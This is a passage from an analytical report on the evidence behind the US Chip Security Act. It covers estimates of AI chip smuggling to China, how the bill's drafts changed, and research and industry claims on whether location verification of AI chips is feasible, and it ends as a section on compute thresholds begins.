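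Other evidence in the paper supports a similar total but is not fully independent of the simulation. Grunewald and Fist found 57 online listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applied to every listing, these averages give 98,400 chips, close to the 100,000 in the paper's summary. But some of the listings may be fake, and the search that produced them also helped set the number of sellers in the simulation. The founder of a Chinese start-up also guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country.

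In October 2023, the researchers estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They later raised their median estimate elevenfold because journalists had uncovered deals involving thousands of chips at a time.

The paper is more cautious in some places than in others, as Brass and Aarne's was. The summary presents the estimate as "a high-level distribution of possible outcomes". A few pages later, the researchers write that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips" reached China, and later that a total above 100,000 is "more likely than not". A statement that is more likely than not can be wrong almost half the time, so "strongly suggests" is too strong. In arguing for a bigger BIS budget, the researchers also describe 2,100 chips as less than 2 percent of the year's smuggling. That is correct for the median estimate,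 but if the true total were 10,000, it would be 21 percent.

Grunewald and Fist also recommended that chip designers add location verification, and cited the Chip Security Act, introduced a month earlier, as a bill that would require it. They were therefore among the main supporters of a solution to the problem whose size they had estimated, though they published their model so that others could change the assumptions.

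Advocacy papers left out the range. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave only the figure of 140,000. ASF and GeoComply wrote in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* that "up to 30%" of China's capacity to run AI models and "up to 40%" of its capacity to train them relied on smuggled chips. These related estimates came from the same research, in which Grunewald and Fist had given ranges of 1 to 30 percent and 1 to 40 percent, with medians of 6 and 10 percent. Their percentages applied only to the computing power that China acquired in 2024, but ASF and GeoComply applied them to the country's AI capabilities in general.

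Congress, however, mostly did not cite the number. It does not appear in Moolenaar's letter, Scott's opening statement or the body of the select committee's 2026 report. Instead, the committee listed six criminal cases from 2025 and 2026. In one, a defendant pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In the largest, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

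Criminal cases are better evidence than a simulation that smuggling happens, because prosecutors have to name people and shipments and defend their claims in court. They include only the smugglers who got caught, so they are less useful for estimating the total, but they still allow a rough check. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, servers with 2,400 chips cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the Super Micro case would involve about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the median estimate for 2024. The charges are not yet proven, and the committee's summary doesn't include the years of the shipments, but a case that size makes the bottom of the range look less likely.

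Huang's testimony also supports the conclusion that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told Scott, according to Mollman. Better figures would have to come from the chips themselves, and Grunewald and Fist gave that as one reason for wanting location verification.

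## What did the bill text keep, drop or add?

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for every advanced AI chip leaving the United States. Under the latest public text, from June 2026, the Commerce Department could let a company comply by having inspectors count its chips instead. Supporters kept calling the bill a tracking requirement after its drafters had made tracking optional.

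Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. The two are almost identical, but Cotton's has Commerce coordinate its studies with the Secretary of Defense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, is an amendment in the nature of a substitute (ANS), which replaces a bill's whole text. In August, Huizenga's side adapted the rewrite for that year's defense bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but Congress left the amendment out of the defense act it passed in December.

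The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another rewrite 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the rewrite's main clauses. It is a blog post by a writer who says they have no legal background. On June 28, Huizenga filed the newest version as an amendment to the next defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

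| | May 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a study |
| What a mechanism must do | "implement location verification" | "implement location verification" | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Limit on the requirement | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | Same | Same, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | "Feasible and appropriate", and consistent with the study's recommendations |
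| Named ways to comply | None | Audits, company certifications, pings, other methods | Audits, attestations, pings, other methods | Same as March |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce "shall" require any it finds appropriate | "shall" | "may" | "may" |

The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). China's government had already denounced the plan to attach the chip measures, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 4, Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act and that the final text could appear within days. His description of the act, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", fits the June amendment better than the original bill.

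### "Will improve" and "may help"

The sense of Congress in the introduced bill predicts that chip security mechanisms "will improve compliance" with export law and "may help with the detection of smuggling". The less certain prediction is about detecting smuggling, which is the main reason for the bill.

The two predictions are compatible if "compliance" refers to honest companies, which might keep better records whether or not the government ever catches a smuggler. Brass and Aarne made a similar distinction, expecting an imperfect check to deter ordinary firms more reliably than determined ones. But the confident sentence also predicts better protection from "bad actors", which depends on detection, and the next sentence describes detection as uncertain.

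The sense of Congress then bases a larger claim on "may help", which is that detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to American partners. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate prepared for Congress on the March 2026 version, predicts that the government would deny more export licenses. Both could happen if the government refused suspicious buyers and gave trusted ones easier terms, but the sense of Congress includes only the easier terms.

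The July draft added that illegal diversion of chips, particularly to China, "is a significant and growing issue". This is an unhedged statement of fact in a section meant for opinions. Grunewald and Fist had published their smuggling estimate a month earlier, but it covered only 2024, so it couldn't show that the problem was growing. The drafters may have had other evidence, such as briefings or criminal cases, but readers can't tell from the bill.

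The June 2026 amendment omits the sense of Congress, which contained both predictions. The August 2025 draft was also an amendment to a defense bill but kept the whole passage, so the format doesn't explain the omission.

### From finding a chip to ruling out a country

The introduced bill required mechanisms that "implement location verification" and didn't define the term. An official could have read it as confirming the address on the license, or only the country. By March 2026, the bill text required the mechanism to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. In the June text, a destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce adds.

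This is close to the narrower problem that Brass and Aarne thought timed signals could solve. The bill text does not include the city-level reporting that Moolenaar requested. The change also probably explains why the select committee's April 2026 report emphasized reliability. That report described a bill that another committee had rewritten a few weeks earlier.

The July draft made the more important change by listing ways to comply. One is the researchers' method, which the bill text named for the first time, as "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". The others are periodic audits, certifications by American companies that control their chips continuously, and anything else the Secretary finds convincing.

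Chip owners can get past audits, as the smuggler in Malaysia did before shipping the chips to China. Rehman points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips around before the visit. Company attestations suit a firm like Google, which runs its own data centers and tracks its own equipment, but they give little assurance when they come from a reseller that the government already distrusts. The July draft had accepted attestations only from firms with American headquarters and their subsidiaries. The June text nevertheless allows them from any entity "determined by the Secretary to be reliable".

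In the March and June texts, any mechanism Commerce chooses, even a listed one, must enable "reliable verification", so an official could reject an easily fooled audit. The June amendment also lets requirements vary with the risk, so Commerce could require audits in one region and pings in another.

Descriptions of the bill changed more slowly than its text. On March 25, 2026, FDD Action wrote that the bill would require chips "to have location verification mechanisms before export". That was accurate for the bill as introduced, but not for the version the committee approved the next day. In his own press release, Huizenga promised "technical security measures", although an inspector with a list of serial numbers could be enough to satisfy the bill. On December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". The June amendment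 would allow Commerce to require something like that, but would not oblige it to.

### What "feasible and appropriate" requires

Every version limits the main requirement to techniques ("technology" in the August version) that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce would have to decide whether any method met that condition.

Under the bill as introduced, if Commerce had concluded that timed signals didn't yet work well enough, it would have had to choose between requiring a weak substitute and arguing that the law required nothing. The newer text added audits, which mostly removed this problem because inspectors can already count chips. A legislator can therefore vote for it while doubting that location verification is ready, which was hardly possible in May 2025.

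Commerce would have up to a year to write its rule, but the clause would require it to judge techniques as they stood on the day the bill became law. A method that became practical six months later would not qualify for the first set of requirements, even if officials preferred it.

The June amendment requires a study before the rule. Commerce would start the study on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and finish them within a year. The study must analyze costs and recommend mechanisms that are "technically feasible, cost-effective" and able to detect diversion. The eventual requirement would apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations", so an unfavorable report could narrow it. This wording replaced "to the maximum extent practicable", which would have pushed officials to do as much as they could.

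Every full draft of the bill requires Commerce to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale, a caveat that most advocacy papers left out. The introduced bill gave Commerce a year to produce the estimate, although location verification became compulsory after 180 days. The June amendment allows two years for the estimate but one year for the rule. The amendment's initial study must consider whether the mechanisms would work, but does not have to include the estimate.

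Originally, license holders had to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or shown signs of tampering. Under the March text, the rule had to require a report whenever a mechanism failed "to confirm" that a chip had *not* gone illegally to a destination of concern. If the mechanism used timed signals, an honest owner with a slow connection could fail this check repeatedly, a problem the public campaign barely mentioned. The text allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, and in June the drafters made the reporting rule something the regulation "may include" rather than must include.

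The later bill text delayed stronger mechanisms and made them optional. The May 2025 version gave Commerce one year to assess them and up to two more to require any it found appropriate. The March 2026 version allowed two years for each step and let Commerce decide to require nothing. Rehman calculated a worst-case wait of about four years.

The August draft gives Commerce two years to complete an assessment but only one year to report the results, an error that later drafters fixed. Someone also left a bracketed question beside a record-keeping clause: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" These checks on wording are useful, but no draft includes a comparable note asking how anyone knows that a mechanism will work.

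### Kill switches, registers and costs

The July draft added that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a geofencing mechanism or hardware-based location verification. By June the hardware clause covered any location mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware". The act therefore does not direct Commerce to require the self-disabling chips that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted. It does not ban such chips, and Commerce could still use any powers it has under other laws. But the clauses limit how far Commerce could use this act to fix a weakness in the research proposal, whose timed signals are trustworthy only if the hardware protects the chip's secret key.

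The drafters also limited the burden on companies. They exempted firms that only manufacture chips to others' designs, and products not meant for data centers. A waiver lets Commerce suspend the requirements after giving Congress a detailed analysis. In the July draft, Commerce could do this only after trying a rule against foreign-made chips. In the June version, the waiver covers mechanisms that put "an undue burden on United States competitiveness", but has added conditions about national security and whether other export powers have failed. That version also lengthens the notice to Congress from seven days to thirty.

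The provision for a record of exported chips grew stronger. All the full texts let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like the central register that Brass and Aarne recommended. At first, only companies with an export license or similar authorization had to supply information for it. In June 2026, that duty was extended to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. Keeping the record is still optional for Commerce, which Rehman considers a mistake.

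The bill contains no cost figure from the research. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for ten employees at an average of $240,000 a year. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate is twelve times the $1 million in Brass and Aarne's summary, but the budget office counted staff, whom Brass and Aarne had left out, and did not mention landmark servers.

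The budget office's estimate, which covers the cost of ten officials, also leaves out what chip companies would spend on complying, including the cost of locating chips. Federal law requires the office to flag large costs that a bill imposes on businesses, but it did not count new conditions on export licenses as such a cost because nobody is entitled to a license. It counted only the duty of unlicensed companies to supply information, which it expected to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year.

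### Inferring where the ideas came from

Bills have no footnotes, so anyone tracing a bill's origins has to rely on sponsors' statements, dates and shared wording. In the grades below, "documented" means a sponsor pointed to the source. "Probable" means a specific phrase or idea matches and the dates fit, and "possible" means other sources would explain the match equally well.

| Possible source | Evidence | Grade |
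|---|---|---|
| Select committee's DeepSeek report, April 2025 | Huizenga's announcement of the bill refers to it; the committee's leaders co-sponsored the bill | Documented for the problem, probable for the remedy |
| IAPS and CNAS research, 2024 | Landmark servers, a chip register, easier exports in return | Probable for the research as a whole, possible for either report |
| Commerce licensing rule, early 2025 | It already named delay-based location verification | Possible |
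| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Huizenga linked the bill to it; the 2026 text also focuses on places "of concern" | Ruled out for the 2025 bill, possible for the 2026 changes |
| Industry pressure | Longer deadlines, exemptions and a competitiveness waiver | Possible |

The evidence is strongest for the select committee's investigation as a source for the bill. Rep. Bill Huizenga's office said in a press release that the committee's report had highlighted "this issue", and the House record lists the committee's chairman, Moolenaar, and senior Democrat, Krishnamoorthi, among the original co-sponsors. The bill extended the report's recommendation from high-risk countries to every foreign country, so its drafters either went beyond the report or used another source.

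The phrase "landmark server" is the closest match with the research. It is too specialized for a legislator to have invented by chance, but several documents used it by July 2025, and a drafter could have heard it from an adviser without reading any of them. Foster, another co-sponsor, also had his own knowledge of chip design. Even when copying is almost certain, similar wording doesn't establish who wrote the original. The House and Senate bills are nearly identical, so one must derive from the other or both from a shared draft, but the earlier introduction date doesn't prove that Cotton's office wrote the original.

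A government rule may have been an intermediate step between the research and the bill. According to Burga, BIS had required applicants for a certain export authorization to be able to verify that chips stayed in the intended country, and had named delay-based location verification as one way to do so. If Burga is right, the method was in federal regulation before it reached a bill, and a congressional drafter could have taken it from officials instead of researchers.

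Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* quotes Huizenga as saying that the bill "directly supports" the president's AI Action Plan. But the plan came out two months after the bill, so it can't have inspired the original text. It could have influenced the later shift from verifying chips' locations to keeping them out of particular countries, since the plan's stated aim was to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern". That language is common in trade policy, though, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

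Rehman assumes that pressure from companies, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The exemptions make some industry influence plausible. But the association's known letter of opposition dates from March 2026, eight months after the July draft extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year. If lobbying caused that change, it happened before that draft and out of public view.

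### What findings do after a bill passes

Formal findings can make a source easier to identify. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, names in its findings the expert working group whose principles it follows, so a reader can look up the group's report. The chip bills don't identify a source this way. The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, includes an unhedged sense of Congress that applications like AI "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). So many reports make this general claim that a reader can't tell which one it came from. A specific claim, such as a number of smuggled chips, would be easier to trace and disprove.

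Courts rarely require Congress to prove its facts. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Courts would probably apply this lenient standard to a chip-tracking law, unless a company could show that the law infringed a constitutional right such as free speech. In some free-speech cases, judges ask whether Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, though they still defer considerably to its predictions.

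A law can survive in court even when the findings that support it are false, as *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) shows. Congress had banned a method of abortion, stating in its findings that no medical school taught the procedure and that a medical consensus considered it never necessary. Evidence at trial contradicted both statements. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that "uncritical deference" to the findings would be inappropriate. The Court still upheld the ban, by five votes to four, because it thought legislators could act while doctors disagreed.

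Doubtful claims can reach judges even when a law has no findings section. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban had none. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices looked to a House committee report for Congress's reasons. A claim about location verification could reach a court the same way, even though the June amendment has no sense-of-Congress provision.

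The June amendment added a clause, absent from the introduced bill, that might make it hard for exporters to get a court to examine the technical evidence. Companies can normally challenge a federal regulation as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. The clause applies a section of existing export law that exempts export-control decisions from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. If Commerce wrongly decided that a technique was "feasible and appropriate", a company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials had exceeded their powers, but its best chance to contest the evidence would be the public consultation that the amendment requires before the final rule.

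## Was the growing confidence based on new evidence?

The growing confidence was based partly on new evidence, but most of the evidence came later. CNAS called country-level location checks "implementable immediately" in December 2024, and Foster told reporters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available. The best evidence that someone can build such a system is Nvidia's own location software, which became public only in December 2025. There is still little evidence that a system would work on a large scale or withstand cheating, and none that it would reduce smuggling.

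### Five reports of one test

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. A researcher then runs a test and gets a result that is four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call that factor of four the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 4 to 1, so the reader should now think the claim 80 percent likely.

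If five journalists report the test, the probability that the claim is true is still 80 percent. Once the result was out, they would have written the same articles whether the claim was true or not, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Five independent tests with the same result would each multiply the odds by four, raising them from even to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent. Someone who mistakes the five articles for five tests will put the chance that the claim is false at about one in a thousand when it is one in five.

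A second report of the same test can make it more certain that the test took place, and a journalist who checks the data adds some evidence. Separate tests can also share a weakness. If five researchers all tried a method only on chips whose owners cooperated, the fifth success would be almost no evidence that the method works when owners cheat.

### The demonstration on H100 chips

Supporters of location verification often cite working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer describes one demonstration, and the Action Fund mentions more than one prototype. Avellar and Grunewald mention only one and call it "rudimentary", a caveat missing from the other two accounts.

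None of these writers names the builder or gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors. Avellar and Grunewald's sentence has no footnote, and the next footnote in the paragraph cites material about Nvidia's later software, which is a different product. The writers may be describing prototypes from different teams, or the same prototype.

The demonstration still suggests, at a minimum, that an H100 can prove its identity to a distant server while the server times the reply. It also used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a regulator could rent landmark servers instead of installing them. But without the measurements, nobody can tell how many honest chips would have failed the same check, or whether the builder tried to defeat the check. If the demonstration justifies a likelihood ratio of four, that ratio counts only once, however many later documents cite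 the demonstration.

### What Nvidia said, and what it built

On May 19, 2025, AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had recently acknowledged that a system for sending "limited telemetry", including a chip's location, would be technically feasible to develop. Telemetry is data that equipment reports about itself. The article quotes only the description of the data, and "technically feasible to develop" is the writer's paraphrase. The Action Fund quoted those words as Nvidia's own. It may have worked from Nvidia's original statement, which could well contain them, or it may have turned a paraphrase into a quotation.

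The Action Fund also changed the subject of Nvidia's statement from telemetry to "software-based location verification", which matters more than the change in punctuation. Telemetry is only as trustworthy as the software that sends it, and that software runs on the owner's machine. Verification has to work even when the owner wants to lie. Transformer also strengthened the claim, writing that Nvidia says its chips "can already gather this telemetry data". Unless the reporter had a separate statement in mind, this turned something Nvidia could develop into something it already had. The Action Fund's page ends with the claim that "industry concedes feasibility", although only one company had conceded this and the industry's trade groups were arguing the opposite.

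Even in its narrow form, the statement is useful evidence. Nvidia had resisted endorsing the bill, and a company that doesn't want a rule has little reason to say it could comply if it couldn't.

Much stronger evidence came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were. The software times the chips' communication with servers that Nvidia runs, according to the Reuters story, which The Standard published as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the estimates would be about as good as those of other internet-based services.

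Nvidia's first public statement described a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring the health, integrity and inventory of a company's chips, and did not mention location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* therefore reported that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate anything. The day after the Reuters story, Nvidia published a blog post with more detail. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that Nvidia also planned to make the software open-source so that outside security researchers could examine it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* then stated that the software can detect where chips are, without repeating the earlier reservation.

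The reporters had good reason to remove their hedge. They had said what was unconfirmed, and they changed their wording after the company supplied more information.

The software also supports much of what Brass and Aarne had proposed nineteen months earlier. It times signals to known servers and uses security features already on the chip. But Nvidia started with its Blackwell chips, which have more of those features than earlier generations. The launch therefore doesn't show that an update would work equally well on the older chips that smugglers had already taken to China.

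The bigger limitation is that installing the software was optional. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this could make it less effective against smugglers, who would not install it. Nvidia decided in December 2026 to require the tool at neoclouds outside the United States, which partly addresses this problem for those customers.

Foster's November 2026 account goes further than Nvidia's public statements. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the bill's requirements in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

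Foster's account is hearsay from a sponsor of the bill who also plans stricter legislation for the new year. He may be reporting the conversation accurately, but it is unclear what "this" meant. By 2026 the bill allowed companies to comply through inspections or written attestations as well as timed signals, so an engineer could have said "of course" while thinking of an inventory count. After Nvidia's own announcement, Foster's account adds little. It would have been much more informative in May 2025, when he first said that the technology was available.

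### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new" and "untested." A legal duty to track AI chips is new, but the method is older. The unsigned technical document on location verification lists research from 2001 on finding internet computers by timing signals. "Untested" was hard to defend because three months earlier Nvidia had announced software that did something similar. The association had a better case if it meant that nobody had tested a requirement covering every exported chip.

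In July 2025 the association and TechNet, another industry group, had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, Transformer reported. The request was sensible, but it would also have delayed a rule the companies disliked. Chip companies bear the cost of compliance, and they lose sales if foreign customers distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead.

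Readers can discount an interested opponent's statement without ignoring it. Suppose, for illustration, that the association would call the requirements potentially infeasible 90 percent of the time if they were infeasible, and 60 percent of the time if they were feasible. Its statement is then 1.5 times as likely if the requirements are infeasible as if they are feasible. A reader who was 80 percent confident that the requirements were feasible should drop to about 73 percent. The same reasoning applies to supporters with something to gain, such as GeoComply, which sells location checks to betting and streaming companies.

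Engineers outside the dispute are harder to find. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* interviewed several, and their answers depended heavily on the kind of tracking they had in mind. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security processors for chips, described a chip that calculates its position from the response times of known servers. Inside a private data center, the owner could set up impostor servers so that the chip calculates the wrong position. Best thought this could be solved by having the chip authenticate the servers, and that the chip could then determine "to a limited degree" that it was in North America and not northeast Asia.

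Two other engineers sound much more negative, but neither was discussing timed signals between a landmark server and an AI chip. Mike Borza of Synopsys warned of "huge costs" and easy evasion for devices that locate themselves by radio and stop working in forbidden places. Erik Wood of Infineon said location tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, but that figure came from a 2020 study of programming and testing cheap chips in secure rooms. Quoting either of them against the Chip Security Act could mislead Congress, even if the quotation were accurate.

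### What researchers have tested

The unsigned document takes its figures on precision from Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz (2022), who located computers in Europe, and Peiyao Sheng and colleagues (2024), who did the same in the United States. Neither study involved AI chips. Sheng's team designed its method to stay accurate even if someone took over some of the landmarks. The team typically sent 20 signals in a row and kept the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal down.

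Both studies came out before Brass and Aarne's report, so they were not new evidence when the unsigned document cited them, even though they were new to most readers of the policy debate. Nothing in them justified more confidence in 2025 than in 2024.

AI Frontiers may have overstated an earlier result. The article cites "previous research" for good accuracy "globally" with fewer than five hundred landmarks, without naming the study. The closest match is Sheng's American study, which used 450 landmarks. If that is the source, the article applied a result from one country with excellent networks to the whole world.

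An older experiment gives the error rates that the policy papers lack. In *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet*, Abdou and van Oorschot (2018) described a system that checks whether a computer is inside a triangle formed by three trusted servers. They tested it on 80 research computers in North America, using 34 different triangles. The system wrongly accepted 1 percent of the computers outside the triangles and wrongly rejected 2 percent of those inside. Those rates required 600 rounds of measurement per computer. With ten rounds, both roughly doubled.

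These numbers are encouraging, but they leave out computers inside a triangle and close to its edge, which are the hardest to judge and the most like data centers near a border. The 80 computers also weren't set up to fake their locations. Abdou and van Oorschot proposed a defense against owners who relay signals through a machine in the right place, but they supported it with mathematical analysis and had not built it into their public demonstration. They also reported that earlier location methods had failed against attackers, who could fake a position to within a few tens of kilometers of the place they chose.

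Routine network data shows that the timing method can fail chips whose owners are honest. In 2024 a blogger applied the method, which came from a CNAS report, to delays that Microsoft publishes for its own data centers. A signal between Microsoft's sites in Seoul and Busan, both in South Korea, took 10 milliseconds for the round trip, long enough to travel up to 1,000 kilometers each way through fiber. China is only about 390 kilometers from Seoul across the Yellow Sea. A server in Seoul could therefore rule out China only if the round trip took less than 3.9 milliseconds, and a chip in Busan would far exceed that limit.

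The exercise independently supports Brass and Aarne's warning that compliant chips might often fail the check, although the blogger did not measure a failure rate and a landmark server in Busan would fix this particular case.

At least one team has tried a location check on a current AI chip. Using 169 public internet probes, the researchers placed a server with Nvidia's B200 chip within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false sites they tried. They did this without Nvidia's help or secret keys. The test covered only one server at one site, but this kind of evidence should raise confidence because the result could have come out differently.

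James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, the expert who told AI Frontiers that a chip's secret key was hard to reach, relied on Nvidia's public documents. However, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites another Nvidia document to show that the company did not design its security system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might extract the key and leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place.

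Their alternative is to recognize each chip by tiny differences from manufacturing. The chip runs a program in which its many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so it works as a fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record many fingerprints, each produced from a different starting number, or seed. A landmark server would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each seed only once so that the owner could not replay an old answer.

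Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, they identified every chip correctly. They did not test whether the method could determine a chip's location.

Timing may be the harder part. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the signals in a location check take milliseconds. An owner who ran the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometers farther from the server without changing the total response time. Tee and Happel recognized this danger and also wrote that the fingerprints still needed tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport, as well as repeated attempts by experts to break the system.

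### Ten documents, two origins

Most readers will have met the new evidence through one of ten documents, some of which mention more than one item.

| New evidence | Documents that mention it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| H100 demonstration | Transformer; the Action Fund; Dorsey; Avellar and Grunewald | Unidentified builder |
| Statement on telemetry | AI Frontiers; the Action Fund; Transformer | Nvidia |
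| Fleet-monitoring software | The Standard; Deccan Chronicle; Tom's Hardware, in two articles; Avellar and Grunewald; Newsroom America | Nvidia |
| Private assurance | Newsroom America | Nvidia's representatives, as Foster recalled |

The fourteen mentions have only two sources that a reader can distinguish: Nvidia and whoever built the H100 demonstration. The Standard and Deccan Chronicle carried versions of the same Reuters story. The B200 experiment is a third source, though none of these ten documents mentions it. Reuters' unnamed contacts, who said in May 2025 that Google tracks chips in its own data centers, are arguably a fourth. The technical experts who agreed with Foster in the same Reuters story were giving an opinion about existing evidence, not reporting another test.

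The people who explain the evidence overlap even more. AI Frontiers quoted Burga and Petrie, Transformer quoted Grunewald and Petrie, and Semiconductor Engineering quoted Burga. A reader of all three articles would have heard the case for location verification from three people. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page lists Burga, Brass and Aarne together as featured experts.

Avellar and Grunewald's guide relies on Aarne's 2024 report for its description of the method. They thank Aarne for input on the guide, and Avellar did part of the work during an IAPS fellowship. Tee and Happel take the basic method from Brass and Aarne. They did their study in a fellowship at Pivotal Research and thank its funders. Their paper lists Happel's affiliation as TamperSec, a company.

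The overlap exists mostly because the field is small, and a guide that avoided everyone with relevant knowledge would be worse and no more independent. The overlap also hasn't made everyone optimistic, since Tee and Happel accepted the basic method but described a serious weakness in it. The most important confirmation came from Nvidia, which had no wish to prove the think tanks right.

### Can it be built, and would it work?

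"The technology works" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The best-supported claim is that someone can build a system that estimates an AI chip's location from signal delays. Nvidia has built one, the H100 demonstration and the B200 experiment also support the claim, and the underlying physics was never in doubt. Anyone who has become more confident since 2024 that such a system can be built has good reason.

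Whether it works at scale is much less certain. Huang's testimony that Nvidia had deployed its tool doesn't show how well the tool performs, and even a low error rate could cause problems. If the 2018 experiment's 2 percent false rejection rate carried over to AI chips, checking 100,000 compliant chips would produce 2,000 false alarms. Repeating suspicious measurements, as the unsigned document recommends, would clear chips that failed because of brief network congestion, but it wouldn't help a data center whose signals always take an indirect route.

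The claim that the method is hard to evade rests almost entirely on argument. Part of the argument is very strong, because no owner can make a signal travel faster than light. But the check also depends on the secret key, the landmark servers and the allowance for ordinary network delays, and researchers have described weaknesses in all three. Avellar and Grunewald rated the method's effectiveness "High", which they defined as difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a state. They explain in an appendix that the ratings reflect their judgment "rather than empirical testing", but a policymaker who reads only the summary table will not see this. The most useful new evidence would be a trial in which skilled attackers try to make chips in their possession appear to be somewhere else.

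Nobody has shown that location verification reduces smuggling. The closest thing to evidence is a case in which inspection allegedly failed. Prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of sending servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A non-working replica can't answer a cryptographic challenge, so a timed check might have exposed the scheme, or at least shown that the real chips had stopped responding.

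Smugglers would adapt, and chips also go offline for innocent reasons. A missing reply reduces smuggling only if an investigator follows it up. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds could provide the first real figures if the company publishes how many chips stop reporting and what inspectors find when they check.

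## How did compute thresholds travel from papers into law?

California and New York both define the most advanced AI models using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Researchers suggested it as an example in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order adopted it three months later as a stopgap. State legislators then copied it. Most of the detailed research on whether such a threshold makes sense came out after the order.

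The 10^26 threshold is a choice about whom to regulate, so no experiment could show that it is correct. Copying it can also be sensible, because a company that trains one model for the whole country would rather meet one legal definition than ten. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for a shared definition for that reason. But the choice of threshold rests on the assumption that the models most likely to be dangerous are above it, and evidence can test that assumption.

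### Estimating training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training data is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, the number of operations C is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterward takes about four more operations.

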